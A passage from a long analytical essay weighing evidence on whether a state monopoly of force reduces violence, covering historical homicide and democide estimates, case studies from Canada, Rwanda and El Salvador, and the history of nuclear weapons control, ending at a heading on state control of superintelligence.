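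The competition was also dangerous for the competitors. Having more rulers makes it likelier that one will try a new idea, but also that one will start a ruinous war. If each of ten rulers has a 20 per cent chance of starting one, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one will. Europe's rivalry lasted because no one won it outright between 1500 and 1900, but most of the states in it did not survive. Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900.

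## Deaths under weak states and deaths caused by strong ones

The history of feuds and courts doesn't show whether people were safer under weak states or strong ones. To compare the two, researchers usually count violent deaths per 100,000 people a year. At a rate of 30, about 2 per cent of people would die violently over a 70-year lifetime.

### Homicide in Europe since the Middle Ages

*Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (2003), by the criminologist Manuel Eisner, collects about 390 estimates of homicide rates from the centuries before national statistics. Historians derived them from coroners' reports, court rolls and lists of people banished from towns. In 1278, for example, royal judges in London recorded 145 killings over the 25 years since their last visit, or about six a year. London had perhaps 40,000 inhabitants, so the rate was about 15 per 100,000 a year.

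Eisner's average homicide rate for western Europe is 32 per 100,000 people a year in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries and 41 in the fifteenth. It falls to 19 in the sixteenth, 11 in the seventeenth, 3.2 in the eighteenth and 1.4 in the twentieth. According to Independent on Saturday's *Medieval England’s murder hot spots revealed in new ‘killer map’* (2025), he now puts the fourteenth-century rate at about 100 in Oxford, where male students were among the most frequent killers, and at 20 to 25 in London and York. London's rate in 2023 was about 1.2.

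The medieval figures are rough. *Hard numbers*, an article that reassesses the decline, points out that the method assumes authorities recorded killings fairly consistently, which they often didn't. In Amsterdam, perhaps only one killing in ten led to a trial, so rates that rely on trials are probably too low for the early centuries, and the true decline may be steeper than Eisner's. However, better medicine explains part of the decline. About half the homicide victims in mid-nineteenth-century New York lived for more than a day after the attack, and modern doctors could have saved most of those. If half of all medieval victims would survive today, the comparable medieval rate is about 16 instead of 32, still 11 times the twentieth-century rate.

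It is harder to say how much of the decline came from a monopoly of force. Elias's theory predicts that violence falls as states grow stronger, and over seven centuries it did. But Eisner found a poor match when he compared countries. Homicide fell early in the Low Countries, which were a loose association of largely independent units, and in England, where the government had few soldiers. Italian cities had as many as one policeman for every 145 inhabitants, yet Italy's homicide rate was 47 in the sixteenth century, compared with 7 in England, and was still 18 in the early nineteenth. Eisner thinks trust in the state may have mattered more than its power to coerce. If so, a government that gains overwhelming force but loses its citizens' trust should not expect the same fall in homicide.

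The German figures can't settle the argument about the 1495 ban on feuds. The average for Germany and Switzerland falls from 37 in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries to 16 in the fifteenth, before the ban. Eisner thinks most of this drop came from a change in the records, because towns stopped banishing suspects without trial and historians had to rely on court cases.

### People without states

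Medieval Europe had weak states, but the tribal societies that the archaeologist Lawrence Keeley studied in *War Before Civilization* (1996) had none. Keeley argued that scholars had imagined life before the state as far too peaceful. He collected records of these societies' wars and found that they often killed about half a per cent of the population each year. At that rate, he calculated, war would have killed about two billion people in the twentieth century.

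The psychologist Steven Pinker built on this work in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). In his sample of 27 stateless societies, war killed an average of 524 people per 100,000 a year. He estimated that war and genocide together killed about 60 per 100,000 a year in the twentieth century. He also listed 21 archaeological sites where, on average, about 15 per cent of the skeletons showed signs of a violent death.

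The anthropologist Brian Ferguson checked each site on Pinker's list in 2013 and found duplicate entries and several sites with only one violent death. His main objection was that the list brought together unusually violent places. Archaeologists write more about mass graves than about cemeteries with no signs of violence, so anyone who collects published reports of violence will get a high average. Many of the societies that anthropologists observed directly had also been disrupted by colonists, who brought new weapons, new diseases and goods to fight over.

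Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg studied 21 mobile foraging societies, the kind that most resembles how people lived before farming. They found records of 148 killings or lethal attacks, 69 of them from a single society, the Tiwi of northern Australia. In more than half of the 148, one person killed one other person, which looks more like homicide than war.

Small groups also tend to have high rates of death in war for reasons that have little to do with government. If a raid kills five people in a band of 200, its rate that year is 2,500 per 100,000. A country of 60 million would have to lose 1.5 million people in a year to match that. A band can send most of its men to fight, but a large country cannot, so the share of people who die in war tends to fall as societies grow, with or without a state.

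These objections make 524 unreliable as an average for humanity before the state, but they don't show that stateless life was peaceful. Even a fifth of Pinker's figure would be about 105, or three times the medieval European homicide rate.

### Whether war is declining

Pinker also argued that war between states had become rarer and less deadly, especially since 1945. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb replied that the record is too short to show this. They studied wars of the past 2,000 years and found that a few enormous ones caused a very large share of the deaths. When deaths follow this pattern, most periods look safer than they are because they don't include an enormous war.

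Suppose that wars on the scale of the Second World War happen at random, once a century on average. The chance of getting through any 80 years without one is then about 45 per cent, so a peace as long as the one since 1945 would be unsurprising even if the risk of such wars had not changed. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, estimated in 2018 that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it stood out statistically from earlier variation.

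In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller examined separately how often states start conflicts and how deadly their wars become. He found that states had started fewer conflicts since the Cold War, but found no steady decline over the previous two centuries. He also found no sign that wars had become less likely to grow into very large ones.

Pinker can fairly answer that he has reasons to expect peace, such as trade and democracy, and isn't just extrapolating from a trend. But his argument then depends on those reasons. The criticism also doesn't apply to the decline in European homicide, because a homicide rate reflects thousands of separate quarrels and no single event can change it very much. The evidence that people have become less dangerous to their neighbours is therefore much stronger than the evidence that states have become less dangerous to one another.

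### Rummel's count of government killing

Homicide statistics leave out most of the people governments kill. The political scientist R. J. Rummel tried to count these killings, which he called "democide". The term covers unarmed people whom governments shoot, starve, work to death or bomb, but not deaths in battle.

Rummel, in *20th Century Democide*, a chapter from his 1994 book *Death by Government*, put the total for 1900 to 1987 at almost 170 million deaths. Fifteen governments accounted for 151 million of them. He thought the total could conceivably be near 360 million. He collected more than 8,100 estimates from over a thousand sources, covering 219 governments and armed groups. For each, he worked out a low and a high total and chose a figure in between.

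Rummel later raised his total to 262 million. His web page *20th Century Democide* starts from 174 million for the century and adds 38 million deaths in the Chinese famine of 1958 to 1962, which he had previously left out, and 50 million deaths in European colonies, which he had previously put at 870,000.

Critics think this is much too high. Rummel's method gives weight to the largest guesses, even when better evidence contradicts them. If an archive records two million deaths and an exile guesses 40 million, the midpoint is 21 million, more than ten times the archive's figure. His estimate for the Soviet labour camps seems to have this problem. He thought they had killed almost 40 million people in 70 years, but Soviet archives, which opened at about the time he was finishing his book, record fewer than two million deaths in the camps between 1930 and 1953. The archives miss some deaths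 because guards released some prisoners who were about to die, but this can't account for most of the difference. The historian Tomislav Dulić checked Rummel's figures for communist Yugoslavia and concluded that poor sources had inflated those too.

Mao's government took grain from starving villages and punished officials who reported the truth, so it was certainly to blame for a great many deaths in the famine. It is less clear whether it killed these people in the same sense as a firing squad does, and counting them as killed adds 38 million to the total.

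Expressed as an annual rate, like homicide, Rummel's total of 262 million deaths over 100 years is about 82 per 100,000 people, given an average world population of about 3.2 billion. His earlier total of 174 million gives a rate of 54. Matthew White, a librarian who compiled an online atlas of the century's atrocities, attributed 83 million deaths to genocide and tyranny and a further 44 million to man-made famines, which gives a rate of 26 without the famines and 40 with them.

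| Deaths counted | Per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|
| War in 27 stateless societies (Pinker) | 524 |
| Homicide in Europe, 13th and 14th centuries (Eisner) | 32 |
| Homicide in Europe, 15th century (Eisner) | 41 |
| Homicide in Europe, 20th century (Eisner) | 1.4 |
| Democide worldwide, 20th century: 262 million (Rummel) | 82 |
| Democide worldwide, 20th century: 174 million (Rummel's earlier total) | 54 |
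| Genocide and tyranny worldwide, 20th century: 83 million (White) | 26 |

The answer depends mainly on the alternative to a strong state. If life without a state resembles Pinker's sample, even a century that included Hitler, Stalin and Mao was a great improvement. If the alternative is a weak state like those of medieval Europe, lower homicide prevents 30 or 40 deaths per 100,000, and democide may have cancelled all of that gain. Aschenbrenner's feuding towns belong to the second comparison, which is inexact because the medieval figures cover only Europe and mostly leave out war.

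Monopolies of force also do not account for all of these deaths. Rummel himself thought that governments usually commit democide during or soon after a war or uprising. Germany murdered most of its victims in countries it had invaded. Such killings needed a government that nobody at home could stop, but many also needed an armed enemy, who gave the government a motive or an excuse. Armed rivalry and unchecked power can therefore make each other worse.

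Rummel thought the remedy was to divide power. In his 1994 figures, democracies committed only about 1 per cent of the century's democide, nearly all of it against foreigners in wartime. He argued that in a free country, a group planning mass murder would have to win over rival parties, officials and interest groups, and keep the press from finding out. This is good evidence for a constrained state over an absolute one. But he calculated the 1 per cent before he added 50 million colonial deaths to his total. Several colonial powers held free elections at home, which helped protect their voters from being killed by the government but did not always protect people who had no vote.

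### Forts on the Canadian prairies

Comparisons across centuries can't separate the effect of the state from everything else that changed. Two economists tried to isolate that effect by comparing places within one country that came under state control at different times.

The Mounties, a national police force, built forts on the Canadian prairies before most settlers arrived. Pinker had suggested that this was why Canada avoided the violence of the American West. In *Canada's History of Violence* (The New York Times, 2015), Pascual Restrepo compared communities near the forts with those farther away. In 2014, about a century after the settlement, communities that had been at least 62 miles from a fort had 45 per cent more homicides per person and 55 per cent more violent crime than those closer. The difference remained after he allowed for population size and how urban the places were.

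Restrepo then looked at 737 professional ice hockey players born on the prairies. Players from areas beyond the Mounties' reach spent about 1.4 minutes a game in the penalty box, compared with about one minute for the others. The difference held among players of the same age and size who played in the same position on the same team. Police in the players' home towns can't explain how they behave on a rink in another city, so Restrepo concluded that the two groups had grown up with different ideas about when to fight. According to the abstract in Past Speaks' *The Mounties, Hockey Violence, and the Origins of Peace in the Canadian Prairies* (2015), he also found that early policing had displaced violent customs brought by immigrants.

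The evidence is weakest for the period of settlement itself, because there are no homicide statistics for those years. Restrepo instead used the 1911 census, which shows more widows than widowers in remote places and so suggests that many men died young. Murder could explain this, but so could accidents in mines and forests, or wives who were much younger than their husbands. The Mounties also did not choose the sites of their forts at random, so remote places may differ in ways he couldn't measure.

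The effect is also small next to the other rates in this comparison. Canada as a whole had about 1.6 homicides per 100,000 people. If that were the rate near a fort, a rate 45 per cent higher would be 2.3, a difference of less than one death per 100,000.

Restrepo measured violence among settlers, but Indigenous people had a very different experience of the Mounties. In *Killing in the Name Of*, Shantz describes the history of Canadian policing as one of violence against Indigenous people and dispossession. The police who protected settlers from one another had also helped to remove Indigenous people from the land the settlers farmed. A lower homicide rate among settlers is a real benefit, but it can't show whether the monopoly reduced violence overall.

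### Obedience in Rwanda

Rwanda is a useful test because its government wanted peace in some years and mass murder in another. *The Origins of Violence in Rwanda* (Heldring 2019) examines whether a long history of state rule made people more violent, less violent or simply more obedient.

The Nyiginya kingdom expanded from central Rwanda between 1700 and 1897, when the country became a German colony, so some districts had lived under its rule for much longer than others. The kingdom had an army and collected taxes, but it had no writing, formal courts or checks on its rulers. Chiefs, backed by the army, demanded food and labour.

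In 1994, hardliners in Rwanda's Hutu-led government organised the murder of the Tutsi minority. Soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians killed between 500,000 and a million people in about 100 days. In many places, local officials called the men together each morning, named the day's targets and fined anyone who missed a day of what they called "work". By one estimate, 14 to 17 per cent of adult Hutu men took part.

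Heldring compared 1,449 localities. He measured violence by the number of people whom local courts later prosecuted for organising the genocide, killing or trying to kill, as a share of the population in 1991. The average was about 8 per cent. In a simple comparison, the share was three percentage points higher for each extra century a locality had spent under the old kingdom.

That comparison could mislead if the kingdom had conquered richer or more submissive places first, so Heldring also used the distance from Nyanza, one of its early capitals. Places near Nyanza came under the kingdom earlier, but he found no sign that the area had been more fertile or crowded beforehand, and modern Rwanda's capital is elsewhere. When he used only the differences in state history that this distance predicts, an extra century of state rule was associated with a rise of eight points. That rise is as large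 as the average, so the extra century roughly doubled the violence.

The pattern reversed in 1990 to 1993 and 1995 to 2000, when the government was fighting rebels. In those years, places with an extra century of state history had 37 per cent fewer violent incidents. If some places had just been more violent than others, they should have been more violent throughout. Heldring thinks people in places with a longer state history were more willing to follow the government, whatever it wanted. Both effects were stronger where more people owned radios and could hear its instructions.

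He also ran an experiment with 420 people living on either side of a border that the kingdom abandoned in the eighteenth century. They played a game in which following a simple rule cost them money and nobody could tell who had broken it. People from the side with the longer state history followed the rule more often. Where they were born mattered more than where they lived now, so they had probably learnt the habit at home.

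The study counts prosecutions rather than deaths, and places with a longer state history might have been better at prosecuting. Heldring adjusted for the number of courts and tried other data, and got similar results. The length of state history varies across only 50 old districts, so the study's 1,449 localities provide far fewer than 1,449 independent comparisons. The genocide also forced more than half the population from their homes, which makes the later years harder to interpret. The abstract of the journal version, Heldring (2021), claims lower violence only for the years before the genocide.

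If Heldring is right, long experience of a state can make people obedient, but not necessarily gentle, as Elias hoped. Whether that obedience saves lives or leads to more deaths depends on the government. The kind of state may matter too. A similar study of the Kuba kingdom in central Africa, which did have laws and courts, found that descendants of its people were less likely to follow rules that nobody enforced.

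Armed rivalry also played a part in the Rwandan genocide. The hardliners planned it while they were fighting Tutsi rebels, and hoped to destroy the rebels' support. But the killing ended when those same rebels captured the capital, after no court or parliament had stopped it.

### El Salvador since 2022

El Salvador is the clearest recent case of a state gaining a near-monopoly of force very quickly. Two gangs, MS-13 and Barrio 18, had controlled much of the country, extorting shopkeepers and killing people who crossed gang boundaries. In 2015, the homicide rate was above 100 per 100,000, about the same as Eisner's estimate for medieval Oxford.

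A bargain between the armed groups had already reduced the killing once, but only temporarily. After the gangs agreed a truce in 2012, with the government's help, the rate fell from about 70 to about 40. It passed 100 when the truce collapsed.

Nayib Bukele became president in 2019, and by 2021 the rate was down to about 18. The news site El Faro reported that his officials had made a secret deal with the gangs, and the US Treasury imposed sanctions on two of the officials for it. Bukele denied there was a deal. In March 2022, gangs killed 87 people in three days. The legislature declared a state of emergency and renewed it month after month. It let police arrest people without a warrant and hold them for 15 days before they saw a judge.

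The government reported 114 homicides in 2024 and 82 in 2025, a rate of about 1.3. These figures leave out people killed by police in shoot-outs, deaths in prison and bodies in hidden graves. But even if the true rate were twice as high, it would be a small fraction of the 2021 rate.

By the end of 2025, police had arrested about 90,000 people under the emergency, or 1.5 per cent of the population. The government admitted that some were innocent and released about 8,000. Socorro Jurídico Humanitario, a legal aid group, had counted more than 400 deaths in custody by then. That is nearly 2 deaths a year per 100,000 people in the whole country, higher than the official homicide rate for 2025. Some of these prisoners would have died of illness anyway, but human rights groups documented beatings and a lack of medical care.

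Counting only deaths, the policy still prevented far more than it caused. At the 2021 rate, about 1,100 Salvadorans would have died by homicide in 2025. Roughly 1,000 fewer did, compared with a little over 100 deaths a year in custody. Part of the fall may have come from the earlier deal or from gangs that were already weaker. Even so, most Salvadorans could see that their own streets were safer, and Bukele won about 85 per cent of the vote in 2024.

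The courts became less independent as the streets became safer. In May 2021, before the emergency began, Bukele's party removed all five judges of the constitutional chamber and the attorney general. It then forced about a third of the country's judges to retire. The new constitutional judges let Bukele run for a second term in a row, although the constitution had long appeared to forbid it. Legislators later allowed trials of up to 900 defendants at once, and in July 2025 they abolished presidential term limits. That month, Cristosal, a human rights group that had documented deaths in prison, left the country after police arrested one of its leading lawyers.

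El Salvador therefore supports Aschenbrenner's first premise, that a monopoly of force ends private war, but counts against the idea that legal restraint follows from such a monopoly. Bukele's party had already destroyed most of the courts' independence before the emergency began, and one country's experience does not show that peace required this loss. A government with independent judges might have defeated the gangs with fewer arrests, or it might have failed, as earlier governments had. Salvadorans can't yet know what the police will do with their powers once the gangs are gone, and with groups like Cristosal abroad, they may find it harder to learn how many people die in prison.

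### Rare disasters

Average homicide rates are a poor guide to the danger of mass killing by a state. In Eisner's figures, the rate for Germany and Switzerland from 1925 to 1949, a period that includes the Holocaust, was 1.4 per 100,000, lower than in the previous 25 years. Anyone who judged the German state by how well it protected people from ordinary murder would have thought it was improving.

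A long record without massacres is only limited evidence that a government is safe. If a government goes 100 years without massacring its people, we can rule out only an annual risk above about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, even if we assume the risk was constant. A state with a 3 per cent chance each year of killing a tenth of its people would kill an average of 300 per 100,000 a year, far more than murderers did in medieval times. The risk is probably much lower in a settled democracy, but the record is too short to prove it, so that belief has to be based on knowledge of what restrains the government.

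Researchers can get more years of evidence by studying more countries, but that helps only if the countries are similar enough and the future resembles the past. The totals also depend heavily on a few governments. China under communist rule accounts for about 77 million of Rummel's 262 million deaths, and without it his worldwide average rate would fall from 82 to about 58.

Armed rivals can also go a long time without a disaster, and a nuclear war could kill more people in a day than centuries of feuding, so a quiet century is weak evidence for either side. Very different losses can also have the same average. If violence kills 100 in every 100,000 people each year, the average is the same as for a one in 1,000 annual chance that everyone dies, but in the first case the survivors can still change their government.

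## Nuclear weapons: monopoly at home, rivalry abroad

The atomic bomb is the closest precedent for a weapon so strong that a state would want to hold it alone. The US Army built the first bombs in secret during the Second World War through the Manhattan Project, and private companies ran most of the project's factories. After the war, Congress had to decide who would own the factories, the nuclear material and the bombs.

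### Owners, custodians and users

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, in charge of making atomic weapons. The president appointed its five members with the Senate's consent, and they could have no other job. The Commission owned all fissionable material in the country, including the plutonium and enriched uranium used in bombs. It could lend some to a hospital or laboratory, but never enough for a weapon. It also owned every plant able to produce a bomb's worth of material in a reasonable time. Nobody could lawfully make or acquire an atomic weapon without its permission. The Commission itself could build bombs only with the president's express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year.

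Companies kept running the plants under contract, but they had to follow the Commission's security rules, accept frequent inspections and ask before subcontracting work. At Hanford, in Washington state, DuPont had built and run the reactors that made plutonium, but it wanted to leave after the war, and General Electric took over in 1946. The government owned the reactors, so DuPont could not take them with it as Weber's vassal could take his horse and armour home. The contractors that work on American warheads today have no say in where the military aims them or whether it fires them.

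The law also separated the people who held the weapons from the person who could order their use. According to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a commentary on the law, Truman's administration feared that the military might use the bombs too soon, so the civilian Commission kept almost all of them. From Eisenhower's presidency onwards, the armed forces held nearly every weapon, but they still needed the president's authority, given directly or delegated in advance, to use one.

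Congress later let companies own licensed reactors, from 1954, and nuclear material, from 1964. The 1964 law left the government's power to regulate the material intact, according to CustomsMobile's notes on the federal code. The state therefore kept its monopoly on the weapons without owning all the material that could be used to make them.

The controls were not perfect. In 1965, a private plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, could not account for about 100 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for several bombs. Some investigators suspected that it had gone to Israel, but nobody proved it. Still, no private group is known to have possessed a nuclear weapon. Keeping these weapons out of private hands was easier because enriching uranium takes large plants that are hard to hide, and uranium, unlike an AI model, cannot be copied.

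### One person's decision

Presidential control of the bomb began as a restraint on the army. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the head of the Manhattan Project reported that another bomb would be ready in about a week. General George Marshall replied that the army must not drop it on Japan without the president's express authority.

Today the US president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement. *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* (IBTimes UK) cites the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, for the view that this power comes from the president's role as commander-in-chief. Senior officers may advise him but have no formal veto. They must refuse an unlawful order, but the procedures are meant to ensure that a valid one is carried out. Further down the chain, two officers must act together to launch a land-based missile, which can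 stop a rogue officer but not a rogue president. In 1973, Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order had come from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him.

The historian Garry Wills argued in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the atomic bomb had changed the presidency well beyond giving it the power to order a launch. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing what it was for. Wills thought presidents had continued to act in secret like this. A weapon that might be needed at any moment seemed to require a commander-in-chief who was always on duty, supported by secret agencies and budgets. Legislators can't question a decision they don't know about, so secrecy gave the president more power even where the law had not changed.

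The bomb's effect is hard to separate from that of the Cold War, which would probably have produced spy agencies and a large standing army anyway. Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt had also claimed sweeping wartime powers before anyone had a bomb. The Atomic Energy Act created a joint committee that became one of the most powerful in the history of Congress, but it oversaw budgets and reactors and never had a vote on whether to launch.

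In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), Harvard literature professor Elaine Scarry argued that nuclear weapons are incompatible with the US Constitution. Congress has the power to declare war, and she reads the Second Amendment right to bear arms as a way of spreading authority over force through the population. A president who wants a conventional war has to persuade legislators to approve it and many people to fight it, and either group can stop him, but he can start a nuclear war with the help of very few people. Scarry considers a government that can kill millions in this way a monarchy, even if it holds elections.

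American raids on Japan illustrate her argument but also show a weakness in it. In March 1945, about 280 bombers carrying some 3,000 men burned much of Tokyo and killed around 100,000 people. In August, a single bomber with 12 men aboard killed roughly as many at Hiroshima. The president needed far fewer people for the second attack, but the 3,000 men over Tokyo had not refused to take part either.

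Defenders of sole authority say a president might have little time to respond to an attack. A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast could arrive in half that time. Once officers had detected the launch and checked the warning, the president might have less than ten minutes to decide. An enemy who thought Congress had to vote first might be more tempted to attack. Defenders also say that giving generals a veto would put soldiers above an elected president.

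This argument is reasonable for an attack already under way, but the president can also order a first strike. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026) points out that many civilian and military officials had to plan even the American attack on Iran, whereas a nuclear order could take minutes. It calls for the president to consult congressional leaders, or get their authorisation, before any first use, with possible exceptions such as an imminent nuclear attack.

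Sirota's *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World* quotes a stricter bill, which would ban spending on a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. A strike would count as a first strike unless the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had confirmed to the president that an enemy had used nuclear weapons against the United States or an ally.

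The stronger objection to such laws is that they could weaken promises to defend allies. During the Cold War, the United States promised to defend western Europe with nuclear weapons, even against an invasion by ordinary troops. Soviet leaders would have had less reason to believe that promise if it had depended on a vote in Congress. Pakistan casts doubt on the separate view that speed requires a single decision-maker. Indian missiles could reach it within minutes, yet it officially leaves nuclear decisions to a committee of ministers and commanders. In practice the army dominates the committee, so this arrangement is far from what Scarry wants.

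### Four years of sole possession

From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. In June 1946, its representative at the United Nations, the financier Bernard Baruch, offered to give them up under certain conditions. A new international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mines onwards, and inspect all other nuclear work. It would punish any state that broke the rules, and no great power could veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the system was working.

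Baruch wanted to do for the world roughly what Congress was about to do for the United States. Congress even allowed for this in the Atomic Energy Act, which said that any international agreement Congress approved would override conflicting parts of the law.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban the weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and then work out controls. He also refused to give up the veto. Under Baruch's plan, the Americans would still have had bombs when the Soviet Union admitted inspectors and submitted to an authority in which America's friends had a majority. Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to disarm with only a promise to rely on. Neither side would go first, as Hobbes would have expected. Stalin might have refused any terms, since he already had his own bomb programme and spies inside the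 American one. In December, ten members of the UN commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and it went no further.

In articles and speeches from 1945 to 1948, the philosopher Bertrand Russell made the more drastic proposal that the United States and its allies use their monopoly to create a world government, and threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused to join. He expected Stalin to give in. If Stalin did not, Russell thought a war then would be less terrible than a later one in which both sides had atomic bombs. He later denied having held this view, then admitted in 1959 that he had.

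Russell's threat would have been weaker than he supposed. The United States had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in 1946 and 13 in 1947. It had few aircraft that could carry them, and it had sent most of its soldiers home. The stockpile was much larger by May 1949, when a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and reduce industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but it still did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from overrunning western Europe.

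The American monopoly on the bomb did not stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin for almost a year from June 1948. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, about four years earlier than American intelligence had thought likely. The secrecy rules in the Atomic Energy Act had stopped the United States from sharing nuclear research with Britain, whose scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, and in 1947 British ministers decided to build their own bomb.

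Truman had other reasons not to attack. Americans were tired of war, and a surprise attack on a recent ally would have horrified many of them. But his restraint is weak evidence of how a government would behave if it could defeat all its rivals, because the United States could not.

### Waltz and Sagan

After the American monopoly ended, some scholars came to think that armed rivalry might be safer with nuclear weapons than without them. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made this case in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981). He argued that governments start wars when they expect to win with acceptable losses, and that nuclear weapons give them little reason to expect this. A defender can deter an attacker that has more bombs, as long as some of the defender's own will probably survive a first strike.

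Suppose that losing its own cities would be 100 times as bad for an attacker as conquering a neighbour would be good. The attacker gains only if it is more than 99 per cent sure of destroying all the neighbour's nuclear weapons. This would solve Hobbes's problem of the first blow, because striking first no longer makes anyone safe. Waltz thought new nuclear states would be as careful as the old ones, since even a brutal ruler wants to keep his capital city. Waltz wanted nuclear weapons to spread slowly, so that each state had time to adjust.

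Scott Sagan, another political scientist, objected that Waltz treated a state as one careful person. The people who handle the weapons belong to large organisations with fixed routines, and they often have reasons to hide mistakes. Officers may also favour a preventive war when civilians do not. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that complicated, fast-moving systems will sometimes fail in ways nobody planned for. Extra safeguards can make this worse by adding complexity.

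Several documented accidents and false alarms support him:

- In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps needed to explode. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented it.
- In January 1968, a B-52 with four hydrogen bombs crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland. Planes circled there so that commanders could tell whether silence from the radar meant an attack. A nuclear explosion in the crash could have looked like the attack they were watching for.
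- In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into live American warning computers, which then showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Officers checked the radars and satellites and found nothing.
- In June 1980, a faulty computer chip worth 46 cents made American screens show incoming missiles. Bomber crews had started their engines before the alert ended.
- In January 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was switched on for the first time in an alert.
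- In March 2022, India fired a cruise missile into Pakistan by accident. It had no warhead, and Pakistan did not retaliate.

Waltz's supporters can answer that none of these incidents led to a nuclear explosion, and that fear of one makes people check before they act. In 1979, a safeguard did work as intended, because the officers could check independent sensors. But at Goldsboro, by the engineer's account, only one switch prevented an explosion, which is much closer to luck. The outcome of the 1983 false alarm depended heavily on the judgment of one Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov.

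The conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 gives some support to both sides of the debate. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) describes it as the two countries' most significant armed conflict in decades. India used conventional weapons to strike air and missile bases that probably have a nuclear role, but both governments took deliberate steps to avoid escalation. Waltz would have expected the caution, but he would have had more trouble explaining why one nuclear state bombed bases where another may keep nuclear forces.

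His theory also depends on the weapons surviving an attack. Kristensen and Korda describe how missiles that carry several warheads, each with its own target, make that survival less certain. One such missile could destroy the missiles in up to ten silos, so a government that fears an attack may feel it has to fire first. Submarines are much harder to find, so a state that has them can wait before responding. But some nuclear states lack a dependable submarine force, and their leaders may have to decide quickly on poor information.

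### Nine arsenals and no treaty

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) estimates that nine countries had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. The stockpile column includes deployed warheads and those stored for possible use. The total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

| Country | Deployed | Stockpile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
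| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | none or very few | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | none or very few | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | none or very few | 60 | 60 |

Between 2,100 and 2,200 of these warheads are on missiles at high alert. The worldwide total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are taking apart old warheads. The number available for use rose by about 130 in a year.

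New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reports that Russia offered to keep to the warhead limit for another year if the United States did the same, and that Moscow says it received no answer. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that in May a conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty closed without an agreed final document for the third time in a row. Under that 1968 treaty, most states promised not to build nuclear weapons, and those that already had them promised to work towards disarmament.

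The leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that nobody could win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing the risks, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported no plans for arms control talks. The next day, Russia's deputy foreign minister said there was no reason to expect negotiations soon, according to Sputnik's *俄副外长：核军控对话近期不会重启* (2026). China is the main obstacle to a three-way treaty. Hindustan Times' *Nuclear-arms control is on hold until China catches up* argues that China won't negotiate until it has as many weapons ready for use as the other two, which the Pentagon expects in about 2035.

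Russia and the United States still tell each other about certain missile launches in advance, and *From declaration to feasibility*, a European Council on Foreign Relations paper, suggests that China could join a three-way version. Such an agreement might prevent a false alarm like the one in 1995, although Norway had announced its rocket launch then and the message never reached the Russian radar crew.

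The nuclear states keep these weapons out of private hands at home, but no authority above them can make them disarm. SIPRI thinks the Israeli and American attacks on Iran in June 2025 showed how vulnerable states without nuclear weapons are to states that have them. Trump said after the Shenzhen meeting, "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard to not have them". South Africa is the only country to have built its own bombs and then given them all up.

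### Seventy-seven years without a nuclear war

The United States and the Soviet Union became nuclear rivals in 1949, and no one has used a nuclear weapon in war since. This is reassuring, but as with the absence of another world war, the record is too short to rule out a risk of 1 per cent a year. Seventy-seven years without a nuclear war are only about twice as likely if the annual risk is 0.1 per cent as they are if it is 1 per cent. Someone who first thought the two risks equally likely should now think the lower one about twice as likely as the higher, and put the chance of a nuclear war in the next 77 years at about 23 per cent.

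That calculation assumes a constant risk, which is unlikely. The world had only two nuclear states in 1950, and agreements placed some limit on the two largest arsenals for most of the years between 1972 and 2026. The long peace is therefore weaker evidence about nine nuclear states with no such limits than about the Cold War.

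## Whether the state should control superintelligence built by companies

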